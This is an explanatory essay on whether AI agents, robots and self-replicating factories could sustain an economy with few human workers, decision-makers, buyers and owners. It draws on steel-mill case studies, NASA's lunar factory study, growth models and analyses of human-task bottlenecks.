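# Could AI-run production sustain an economy with few people involved?

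## What it means for an economy to need few people

In every economy so far, people have done the work, chosen what to make, bought the results, and owned and paid for the equipment. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask whether production could continue if machines and software took over much of what people do, and the answer may well differ by role. The example of a steel plant in Austria helps distinguish these roles.

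### Who works, decides, buys and owns

The steelmaker voestalpine has a mill near the town of Leoben that rolls steel into wire rod, the thick wire that other firms make into products such as ball bearings and the tensioned wires inside railway sleepers. When the mill opened, voestalpine (2017) described it as a "fully automated plant" that had cost €140 million and would produce 550,000 tons a year. The group's own works supply the steel as long bars called billets. According to voestalpine, a gas-fired furnace heats the billets, high-pressure jets clean off the scale, and a single line of rollers squeezes them into wire between 5 and about 60 millimetres thick. Automated cranes move the coils, and software controls the flow of material.

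The rolling line itself probably needs very few workers, judging by mills elsewhere. 吕 (2026), reporting for Hebei Daily in *现代工厂里 机器人工友炼钢忙*, found hardly anyone on the floor of the rolling shop at Delong Steel in northern China, because the company had moved most operations to a control room. A robot prints the identification number on coils whose surface can be hotter than 600°C, a job that people used to do by hand. Six high-speed cameras photograph the steel strip and an AI model picks out defects, with a stated accuracy of 90 percent; staff then decide what to do about them. 直播南京's *老师傅带“AI徒弟”，大模型来炼钢！* (2026), a short item from a Nanjing broadcaster, reports that one line at Meishan Steel is over 99 percent automated, with one person at one post. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from coverage of a trade conference.

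Counting only the jobs on a production line also leaves out the people who repair the rollers, order the ore and answer customers. The voestalpine group reported the equivalent of 48,800 full-time employees, 1.8 percent fewer than a year earlier (voestalpine, 2026). Its *Annual Report 2025/26* lists 14,914 of them in the division that includes the wire mill.

Deciding is a different role from working. A decision-maker is a person whose choice can change what a plant or an economy makes, how, or for whom. An operator who stops a faulty coil decides far less than the people who order a new mill. In late 2025 the company hired the Italian plantmaker Danieli to rebuild the Austrian mill to take billets 180 millimetres square instead of 150, as SteelOrbis' *Voestalpine subsidiary commissions Danieli for wire rod mill upgrade* (2025) reported. A small group of managers and engineers can make a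 choice like that, and it shapes what the mill can produce for years.

The buyers are nearly all other businesses. Railway customers brought in 55 percent of the division's revenue in the year to March 2026, energy customers 18 percent, the car industry 11 percent and makers of household and consumer goods 2 percent. The division also sells rails, track switches and tubes, so the wire mill's own mix of customers will be different. Households have no use for a three-ton coil of wire, but people are at the end of the supply chain as passengers, drivers and users of electricity.

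Shareholders own the plant through the parent company, voestalpine. In March 2026, Austrian holders had about 55 percent of the shares, North American holders 13 percent and the group's own employees 14 percent, according to voestalpine's *Shareholder structure*. The company says some 26,600 employees hold about 26.3 million shares, an average of nearly 1,000 each. Its *Annual Report 2025/26* proposed a dividend of €0.75 a share for that year, so the average employee shareholder would receive roughly €740, which is a welcome supplement to a wage but far too little to replace one.

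Owners also save, often without noticing. The company earned €2.48 a share and proposed to pay out €0.75. The other €1.73 stays in the business, where it can pay for equipment or reduce debt, so shareholders in effect save about 70 percent of their share of the profit. Building new machines requires someone to forgo spending in this way, which is why owning and saving belong in one role.

These four roles can shrink separately. For example, a private foundation pools the shares of voestalpine's employees, and its management board casts the votes. According to the company's *Disclosures on capital, share, voting, and control rights*, that board first needs approval from an advisory board of twelve, with six members from the employees' side and six from the employer's. Tens of thousands of owners therefore act through two small boards. Similarly, a mill with one operator per line could have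 a million shareholders, and a railway with millions of passengers could leave its timetable to a handful of officials. A shipyard that builds for a single navy may employ thousands of people but have only one buyer.

"Few" can mean a small number of people or a small share of the total. The 26,600 employees own about a seventh of voestalpine, while two shareholders linked to Austrian banks together own more. An economy might keep many owners even if a few of them own most of its property.

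In practice, the roles are still connected, because most people buy and save out of what they earn by working. Ikeuchi's *Economics in the Age of AI*, a thought experiment published by a Japanese economic research institute, recounts an argument by the economists Falk and Tsoukalas that each firm saves money by replacing staff with AI, but if most firms do so, they weaken demand for their own goods, because workers are also customers. The roles are conceptually distinct, but whether an actual economy could lose one and keep the others has to be determined case by case.

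### Automation and AI agents

Automating a task means having a machine do a piece of work instead of a person. A task is smaller than a job. At Delong, the robot took over the whole task of marking coils, whereas the inspection system only spotted defects and left the judgement to staff. The percentage of tasks automated is therefore a poor guide to how many people remain. If machines take over nine of the ten tasks in a job, but the tenth fills half the working day, the firm still needs half the hours it needed before. Ikeuchi, drawing on the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, adds that new tasks can also appear alongside the old ones.

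An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, software and payment accounts. An agent asked to restock bearings for a rolling mill might check the inventory, write to suppliers, compare their quotes, place an order and pay for it. A chatbot that only answers questions could only give advice on how to do this. Even a capable agent usually works under some human direction, meaning that people set goals for machines, approve and correct their work, and take over when they fail. In this example, someone chose to keep the mill running, perhaps set a spending limit, and would step in if the wrong parts arrived.

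Much factory automation involves no agents. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a "closed-loop" system at the Chinese steelmaker Bao Gang United Steel, in which algorithms control smelting that workers used to control by their own judgement. Xinhua credits the system with cutting the average smelting cycle by a minute and a half. Such a system makes one kind of decision repeatedly. Agents matter because they could take on the varied office work that people still did alongside older machinery.

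That is largely why the question comes up now. Steelmakers have long used machines to lift, heat and roll steel. Newer systems are also used for paperwork and for tasks that require judgement, such as assessing the state of a converter (the vessel that turns iron into steel) that is too hot for anyone to observe directly. Xinhua reports that Beijing Shougang, another large producer, has deployed 45 AI agents since the start of 2026, and a vice president of the national steel association expects AI to change procurement, logistics and marketing as well as manufacturing. Xinhua is a state agency and reports the companies' own successes, so its article is better evidence of what the industry is attempting than of how well the systems work. Outside heavy industry, developers have begun to let AI agents run small businesses.

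### Four tests of "sustain"

A highly automated mill that can roll wire today may not be able to keep doing so for decades. An economy sustains its production if it replaces what wears out, obtains its inputs, recovers from shocks, and finds a use for what it makes.

The Austrian mill relies on outside firms to replace its equipment. It took the place of a mill that was already 34 years old when voestalpine announced the project, and Danieli won the contract to build it, according to SteelOrbis' *Voestalpine builds Europe’s most modern wire rolling mill* (2013). About a decade after the new line started up, Danieli is rebuilding it. The mill makes wire, not the rollers, furnaces or control computers it needs, and it would wear out like its predecessor if other factories, and the people in them, stopped supplying these.

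Inputs raise a similar problem on a shorter timescale. The mill needs billets and natural gas. Further up the chain, voestalpine says its sister works in Linz needs 20,000 tons of iron ore a day, about a quarter from an Austrian mine and the rest from countries such as Ukraine, South Africa and Brazil. The Linz works also uses around 1.9 million tons of coke a year, of which the company makes 1.3 million. A system can pass this test without producing all its inputs, since it can trade for them, but then it depends on others' mines, ships and ports. The world economy as a whole can't trade for its inputs because there is nobody outside it to trade with.

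Recovery from shocks is harder to observe until a shock comes, as one did in 2025, when higher American import tariffs cut into the division's sales of steel tubes from June. Managers gradually reduced capacity, looked for savings and continued an earlier move into Middle Eastern and North African markets. Operating profit fell by about a third over the year, to €184 million, but almost doubled between the third quarter and the fourth. Toward the end of the same year, the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted energy markets, which matters to a mill that heats its steel with gas. Running smoothly on an ordinary day would not have helped much with either event, and the response to the tariffs, at least, came from people changing the plan.

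The remaining test is whether the output is used. The capacity of 550,000 tons is only an upper limit on production, and somebody has to want the wire. The annual report describes a year of subdued demand from carmakers, builders and machine makers, in a market with more capacity than orders. The test doesn't specify whose use counts, so wire that goes into a machine that makes more machines would pass, even if no person ever benefits from it.

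### Output, income and final demand

Economists usually measure how much an economy produces by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services made within a country in a given period. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. Suppose a mill sells wire for €20 to a firm that makes it into spokes, the firm sells the spokes to a bicycle maker for €50, and a household buys the bicycle for €400. Adding up the three sales gives €470 and counts the wire three times. GDP includes only the €400, which equals the sum of the value added at each stage (20 + 30 + 350, if the three businesses bought no other inputs).

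Statisticians sort the spending on final goods by who does it, which gives the identity

Y = C + I + G + NX

Y is GDP, C is household consumption, I is investment (chiefly in new machines and buildings), and G is government spending on goods and services. NX is net exports, which are exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because C, I and G already include some foreign goods. Final demand is spending on goods for consumption, investment, government use or export, not on goods used up in making others. The bicycle counts as final demand through C, and a new rolling mill counts through I. The wire in the bicycle doesn't count, but wire that Austria sells abroad does.

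The identity holds by definition, so it doesn't show that anyone will buy the output. Statisticians count unsold wire in a warehouse as investment in inventories, so the two sides balance even when nobody wants the wire. The identity also doesn't determine how large C must be. One country can rely on foreign customers, as voestalpine's division does with only 8 percent of its revenue from Austria, but the world as a whole can't, because every export is another country's import and global NX is therefore zero.

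The same output also appears as income, since whatever buyers pay ends up with somebody. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for work:

labour share = total pay for work ÷ national income

If people receive €60 for work out of every €100 of national income, the labour share is 60 percent, and most of the other €40 goes to owners as profit, rent and interest. The labour share measures pay rather than the number of people working, so it could stay high after most people had stopped working if a small number of engineers were paid very highly. It also does not measure how many people share the owners' part.

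### Running, growing and serving people

An economy that passes the four tests at a constant level of output is running. To grow, it must add equipment faster than the old equipment wears out, or get more from what it has. With K for the stock of machines, δ for the fraction that wears out each year and I for investment in machines,

K next year = K − δK + I

The stock holds steady when I equals δK, and grows when I is larger. If mills last about 34 years, and the old Austrian one lasted at least that long, then δ is very roughly 3 percent. An economy with a hundred such mills would have to build about three a year to maintain its stock, and only a fourth would add to it. GDP would count all four, because it is a gross measure, which means that wear is not subtracted. An economy can therefore have a sizeable GDP and no growth.

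Whether an economy serves people is separate from whether it runs or grows. Human interests are people's wants and welfare, as far as production responds to them. An economy could shrink and still serve its people well if they chose shorter hours over more goods. It could also run and grow while meeting few human interests, and some writers on AI describe scenarios in which competition leads to this outcome.

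In Ikeuchi's thought experiment, AI and robots make all the necessary goods and services, AI supports or even automates much of government, and people no longer need to work for pay. Even then, economic problems remain. Well-placed land, energy, rare metals and political influence are still scarce, and people need a source of purchasing power other than wages if production is to respond to what they want. They may also want to create and explore, which an income alone does not guarantee. A payment to everyone would also leave open who owns and controls the machines, so a gap in power could replace today's gap in income.

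## Whether machines can make everything machines need

The Austrian wire mill buys its equipment from other companies, which buy theirs from others. For an economy to run with few workers, machines somewhere along these chains would have to replace worn-out machines and supply the parts, fuel and tools needed to do so. Closure is the share of its own inputs that a production system can make. Some of the most careful work on closure comes from engineers planning a factory on the Moon, where they could not buy spare parts.

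### Following a robot factory's inputs

A factory in which robots assemble robots needs steel, copper and plastic, so to supply itself it would have to add mines, smelters and a chemical works. All of these use electricity, so it would also need a power station and factories to make the turbines or solar panels. It would need a chip plant, because every robot contains electronics, and a tool factory, because cutting tools go blunt. Trucks or trains would have to carry the ore and the parts. When a gearbox failed, a machine would have to detect the failure, find the cause and fit a new one.

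*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter from a 1980 NASA summer study, sorts such needs into three kinds of closure. A system has matter closure if it can shape materials in every way its construction requires. It has energy closure if it generates enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the processes itself. In the robot factory, ore, chips and tools fall under matter closure, while dispatching trucks and diagnosing the gearbox fall under information closure. Information closure is only partial if people supervise the robots remotely, even if nobody is on site.

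Every gap that engineers fill tends to open others, since a new smelter has parts of its own. Whether this ever stops depends on an average. Suppose the robot factory contains 10,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind in-house takes new machinery with, on average, half a new kind of part in it. Those 5,000 new kinds require another 2,500, and so on, until the total settles at 20,000. With N kinds at the start and r new kinds for each existing one,

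total kinds of part = N + rN + r²N + … = N ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, the total is 100,000. If r is one or more, the list never ends and the system can't achieve closure.

The list evidently does end for the world economy, because people and machines on Earth already make every machine on Earth. The NASA team made the same point about an economy with people in it, but added that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. So the world already has matter and energy closure, but it is still an open question whether machines could take over the work and the control.

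The team measured dependence on outside supplies by dividing their mass by the total mass of inputs needed for replication. If a factory uses 1,000 tons of inputs to copy itself and imports 40 of them, the ratio is 4 percent, so closure is 96 percent by mass. This measure can mislead, because chips weigh very little but robots can't move without them.

The ready-made parts available to the system also matter. In one of the chapter's examples, a working robot stands beside a long row of identical robots that lack only a fuse. It takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour. The robot has in some sense reproduced, although someone else had already done nearly all the work.

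### Growth when machines build machines

In a paper published in English in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. He described an economy as a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others. He also assumed that the labour force could expand without limit as long as the economy supplied the necessities of life, an assumption that fits robots better than people.

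Suppose a machine never wears out and can spend the year either smelting four tons of steel or turning four tons of steel into one new machine. With 100 machines, the best plan is for 50 to smelt and 50 to build. The smelters make 200 tons of steel, which the builders turn into 50 new machines, and an economy that keeps this even split grows by 50 percent every year. Now suppose only 20 of the 100 are smelters. They make enough steel for just 20 new machines, so 60 of the builders stand idle. If all the new machines go into smelting, the economy grows by 20 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. That 50 percent is von Neumann's growth rate, the fastest rate that every part of the economy can sustain at once.

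Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through what happens to standard growth theory when machines can replicate in this way. At present, extra machines add little unless there are people to run them, so the supply of labour holds back output. In the simplest case that the two economists consider, machines can do everything workers do, and

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output can now grow exponentially even if A never improves, because more machines no longer run into a shortage of people. The labour share, BL ÷ (AK + BL), falls towards zero as K grows.

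The result holds even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, as long as firms can keep swapping in machines as they become plentiful, without the number of workers limiting output. Machines also don't have to replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines can build machines but consumer goods still depend on human labour. The stock of machines could then multiply quickly while consumption grew slowly. Closure therefore depends on the industries that supply the machine builders, such as mining, metals, power and construction, rather than on services like hairdressing.

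In this version, investment comes out of the machines' own output, so the yearly change in their stock is

change in K = sAK − δK

where s is the share of output that owners reinvest and δ is again the fraction that wears out. Suppose that machines yield 25 percent of their own replacement cost a year, that owners reinvest all of it, and that 10 percent of machines wear out. The stock grows by 15 percent a year and doubles in about five years, since 1.15⁵ is roughly 2. If the owners spent 60 percent of the output on other things, there would be no growth at all, which is why it matters who pays for new machines.

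In the second case, each new machine also needs just ten hours of human work, perhaps for a final inspection. People can supply 1.5 billion of these hours a year, equal to about 750,000 full-time jobs, so the factories can't make more than 150 million machines a year, however many they could otherwise build. The table starts both cases with 100 million machines.

| Year | Machines in use, no human task (millions) | Machines in use, ten human hours each (millions) |
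|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 201 | 201 |
| 10 | 405 | 405 |
| 15 | 814 | 783 |
| 20 | 1,637 | 1,077 |
| 30 | 6,621 | 1,352 |

The limit on human hours makes no difference for 13 years. After that, the total number of machines ever built rises in a straight line instead of compounding. The number in use grows more slowly, because more machines wear out each year as the stock grows, and it levels off at 1.5 billion. Cutting the human task from ten hours to one would raise the limit on production tenfold, but growth at 15 percent would reach the new limit in another 16 or 17 years. A part that the system can't make and can import only in a fixed quantity each year would have the same effect.

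Land and minerals also constrain growth. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and they model them as slowing growth rather than stopping it. Once machines do the work, the long-run growth rate in their model is the rate of technological progress divided by the resource share of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and the resource share is 5 percent, output grows by 20 percent a year. The same formula gives about 1.5 percent for an economy like today's, where the fixed factor is labour instead of land and receives about two thirds of income. Without technological progress, though, the machine economy would eventually stop growing.

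### The lunar factory

The NASA team tried to design a self-copying system in enough detail to estimate its weight. Freitas and Zachary (1981), a conference paper on the same design, describes a 100-ton "seed", very roughly the weight that four Apollo missions could have landed. Five robots would melt lunar soil into a basalt floor while others dug up more soil. One part of the factory would extract chemical elements from the soil, another would make parts, and a third would assemble them, all under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself.

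The component estimates total 63 to 146 tons, and the estimated power requirement is 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The team called the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle, which seems right given such wide ranges.

The chapter's growth projections are more dramatic, with output reaching about a million tons a year in ten years and roughly all of humanity's industrial output in eighteen. These are working years, each of which the accompanying table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops for the two-week lunar night. The projections also assume that all existing machines cooperate on each new unit so that it starts contributing sooner, which makes the factory grow about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling. If each unit works only on its own copy, annual output after ten working years is 51,200 tons rather than 1.2 million, and after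 eighteen it is 13 million tons rather than 3.7 billion, a nearly 300-fold difference.

The chapter cites closure of 90 to 96 percent, but those figures come from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts", and the team's examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The tonnage of these imports rises as the factory grows. At 96 percent closure, a factory making 100 tons a year needs four tons from Earth. With simple doubling, it would need about 2,000 tons a year after ten working years, the equivalent of some 80 Apollo missions annually.

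Freitas and Zachary estimated closure for the lunar factory, but only for raw materials, by calculating how much soil the robots would have to process to get enough of every chemical element. A design using 18 elements needs 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory, while one using the 84 elements in an estimate based on American industrial consumption needs 2,984. Over 90 percent closure takes only 2 to 14 kilograms in any of the designs, so nearly all the digging is for the last few percent. They suggested that importing the remaining materials might be cheaper. The factory would also have to turn the elements into parts, and having enough silicon doesn't mean it can make chips.

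Later work has the same difficulty. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar manufacturing, treats near-complete closure of all three kinds as the most critical issue. The engineer Alex Ellery is working toward a machine that could make most of its own parts, but it may at first need electronics, motors and sensors from Earth, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, the metallurgist asks whether anyone has a full process plan even for turning iron from space rock into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth, and how a probe would make electrical insulation or package its chips without organic materials. These objections seem strong for space but weaker for Earth, where chemical plants already make insulation in bulk.

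### A doubling time from industrial accounts

On Earth, economists can start from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied von Neumann's method to the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries. He assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

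His more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, sets out the steps. For each industry, he took the materials it uses per dollar of output, the equipment it holds, and how fast that equipment wears out. He then replaced the workers with robots and computing power. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case and works almost around the clock. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Finally, he solved for the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, and allowed for some practical obstacles. The results below assume that factories run as they might in a national emergency.

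| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing replace all labour | 0.79 | about 11 months |
| Costlier mining and construction delays as well | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumption as well | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The economy would not reach these rates at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, like the toy economy with too few smelters. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change, using energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size. If half of all output goes to investment and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Power generation is slow to expand because it needs so much equipment. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the whole economy's growth is limited by the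 time an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. If power stations took two years to do this, the economy couldn't grow faster than 50 percent a year.

Other researchers who assume full automation have reached similar figures. Binder lists Davidson and Hadshar among them, whose 2025 work for the research group Forethought made "industrial explosion" a common phrase in this debate. Some readers think even annual doubling is too slow. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days without worldwide supply chains, and proposes growing robots from biological material. Living things have remarkable closure, but nobody has grown a robot that can build a mine, so the comment is better evidence of what physics permits than of what industry could do soon.

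Binder's calculation is good evidence that materials and power would not by themselves prevent rapid growth. Mining is about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost do little harm. Oil is the exception, and replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would move the doubling time closer to two years. Energy and materials also look adequate in the review by Trammell and Korinek, who note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers over the same time.

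Binder assumes in the same calculation that machines will be able to do the work, so the result is not evidence that they will. He acknowledges that current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what robots and AI will be able to do, rather than about steel and electricity.

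### Unattended factories, vehicles and robots

A lights-out factory can run with nobody on the floor. In 1980, the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots. According to Freitas and Zachary, the plant was supposedly "unmanned", but before it opened the company expected to employ 100 supervisors there for about $70 million of output in the first year. Within five years, it hoped for $300 million of output with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Freitas and Zachary also describe a line already operating at Ingersoll-Rand, which made parts for hoists and winches. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each 12-hour shift, while older methods would have needed about 30 operators for the same output.

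The Chinese steel mills fit the same pattern, with nearly empty rolling floors but people in the control rooms. FANUC's plan came closer to machines making machines, though a plant that buys its motors and chips still depends on parts made elsewhere, as does the robot that plugs in fuses.

Existing equipment can also produce more if it runs without workers, because it can run for more hours. In the data that Binder uses, American construction sites work about 40 hours a week and mines about 46, while power and water utilities run for the equivalent of 140. Mines and construction sites therefore have much more to gain from automation that runs around the clock than utilities, which have little room to improve. If every plant could run all 168 hours of the week, his growth rate with mining costs and delays would rise from 0.59 to 0.95 per year, and the economy would double in nine months. He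 doesn't expect a real economy to achieve this, because equipment has to cool and tools have to be changed.

Driverless taxis, self-driving mine trucks and automated port cranes also remove the operator, but they still need people to clean and repair them and to help remotely when they get stuck. One remote worker who looks after many vehicles can save a lot of labour, though in NASA's terms this is still partial information closure. These machines don't build their successors either, so they provide evidence about the transport and digging steps in the chain and very little about the rest.

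General-purpose robots matter more for a machine economy because they could in principle do the remaining jobs, including repairs. Binder reports that current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its sequel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but only under aggressive assumptions about demand.

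Binder thinks the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them, so a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. This is a fair argument about arms and grippers, but it doesn't show how long an AI could control them before a person had to step in, and neither does a robot's price. Suppose a robot works 8,000 hours a year and needs an hour of human help for every 100. One full-time worker could look after 25 robots, which would save a huge amount of labour. But a billion such robots would need 40 million workers, and the human hours would limit growth much as the inspections did in the earlier example.

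### Chips

Microelectronics come first on NASA's list of vitamin parts, and they may also be the hardest thing for a machine economy on Earth to make for itself. Readers raised this problem in comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. One expected doubling the output of advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the equipment the economy needs, and that building more plants in advance could make up for long waits. He conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that there might be a bottleneck within a larger industry category.

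The tables of what industries buy cover about 400 industries, but the figures for how much equipment they hold cover only about 70 groups. The calculation therefore uses a group average for the equipment a chip plant needs per dollar of output. Even a perfect figure for average costs wouldn't show whether a system can make each specialized machine in the plant. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip could be a partial way around this, because they may be much easier to scale up than those that require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing very fine circuits with light.

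How much this matters depends on how many chips it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion calculations a second could plausibly match a human brain, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At the central figure, a $425,000 server running around the clock replaces about 130 workers. If the true requirement were 100 times higher, the server would replace one or two. At the $70,000 a year that Binder assumes for a worker, it would take more than four years to pay for itself, even ignoring electricity. He found that the economy still doubled in just over two years when costs were ten times his central estimate, but a hundredfold increase would slow growth much more. Binder argues that the slowdown shouldn't last long because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Until it fell far enough, factories might turn out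 robot bodies faster than chip plants could supply the computing power to run them.

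## How the remaining human tasks limit output

Even if chip plants kept up with the demand for robots, a few tasks that only people can do might still limit an economy's output. In the earlier example, ten hours of human inspection per machine stopped exponential growth because every machine needed the full ten hours. Firms can often vary their mix of inputs more than that. Economists describe how much they can do so with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields.

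### Output from machine work and human work

Let M be the amount of work that machines do, H the amount that people do, and Y the output. A common production function is

Y = [aM^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much machine work counts at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily machine work and human work can replace each other. If ρ is 1, a fixed amount of extra machine work makes up for each lost hour of human work. Replacement gets harder as ρ falls, and when ρ is zero or below, nothing can be produced without people. If ρ is very negative, firms have to combine human and machine work in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

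Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how far firms shift towards an input that gets cheaper. If machine work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms use roughly 20 percent more of it per hour of human work when σ is 2, but only about 5 percent more when σ is ½.

Now set a = 0.9, ρ = −1 (so σ = ½) and H = 1. The formula becomes

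Y = 1 ÷ (0.9/M + 0.1)

When M is 1, output is 1, and people receive 10 percent of the income if everyone earns what an extra unit of their work adds. With ten times as much machine work, the first term shrinks to 0.09 and output rises to 5.3. The 0.1 that comes from human work does not change, so output can never pass 10.

| Machine work (M) | Output: human share 10%, ρ = −1 | Output: human share 1%, ρ = −1 | Output: human share 10%, ρ = 0.5 |
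|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 816 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 100 | none |

Cutting the human share to 1 percent raises the ceiling on output to 100. Output has no ceiling in the last column, where the two kinds of work substitute easily, and would be 0.81 × M even if nobody worked.

The ceiling depends strongly on σ. With a human share of 10 percent, the ceiling is 2.7 if σ is 0.3, 10 if σ is 0.5, and 1,000 if σ is 0.75.

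This kind of ceiling limits growth much more than it limits steady production. With ten times the machine work, the economy in the second column could make its original output with only 11 percent of the original human work. A small number of people could therefore keep it going, but they would still be essential. Once machines are abundant, output is about ten times H, so if half of the remaining workers left, output would fall by nearly half.

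### When people must approve the work

The remaining human work might consist mostly of direction. If every unit of output needs h hours of human approval, then

Y ≤ H ÷ h

however much machine work there is. Suppose AI agents do all of a steelmaker's purchasing and a person spends three minutes checking each order. Someone who does this for 1,600 hours a year can approve 32,000 orders. Agents that draft orders ten times faster only make the queue longer.

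The company could raise this ceiling by checking one order in 20, which would let one person cover 640,000 orders, or by approving a monthly budget instead of individual orders. Approval limits output only if the hours it takes rise with the amount produced. A decision to rebuild a mill, like voestalpine's, takes about as long for a large mill as for a small one, so it doesn't limit tonnage.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, limits growth. On this view, firms that run many agents without enough oversight produce work that looks useful but damages the economy's capital. People would therefore still have to set aims, check results and accept liability.

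The strength of this argument depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose one order in 1,000 is wrong and a human check always catches it. If the steelmaker checks one order in 20, about 600 bad orders a year get through per checker. At €50 a mistake, they cost about €30,000, which is probably less than another checker's salary. At €50,000 a mistake, they cost €30 million, and the company would do better to hire 19 more people for each checker it has and check every order. Companies are therefore likely to keep human approval of each item longest where errors are expensive or hard to reverse.

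Choosing the aims may be harder to hand over to AI than checking the results. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices (a standard calculation) quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Weak links

Economists call a task that holds back everything else a "weak link". Michael Kremer based a 1993 theory of development on this idea, inspired partly by the rubber O-ring seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Similarly, output can't grow without a bottleneck task, however much there is of everything else.

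*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this reasoning to AI. Its model has a range of tasks instead of two kinds of work, with σ below one. It builds on Baumol's cost disease, in which industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending because everything else gets cheaper. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, yet people still receive about two thirds of all income. Growth stays steady because the same number of workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In this model, growth explodes only if machines take over every task.

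Some weak links have nothing to do with people. Aghion and his co-authors note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, partly because physics limits how much work a given amount of heat can do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that after 2030 most weak links will be constraints such as limited energy rather than human labour. If so, growth could slow while the need for people kept shrinking, so slow growth would be poor evidence that an economy still needs them.

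Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to put numbers on weak links. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of costs and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

which gives the ceiling of 10 from the earlier example when s is 0.9 and σ is ½. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent at the same σ. They also consider AI that does half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by just under a fifth. It would rise by half if σ were ½ and more than triple if σ were ¾.

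Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income can't be a literal forecast, but it shows that nothing in the model slows growth once machines can do every essential task.

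These numbers are less reliable than they look because the paper is a preliminary draft and its measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over by each decade. By that measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The two economists estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but that figure falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported.

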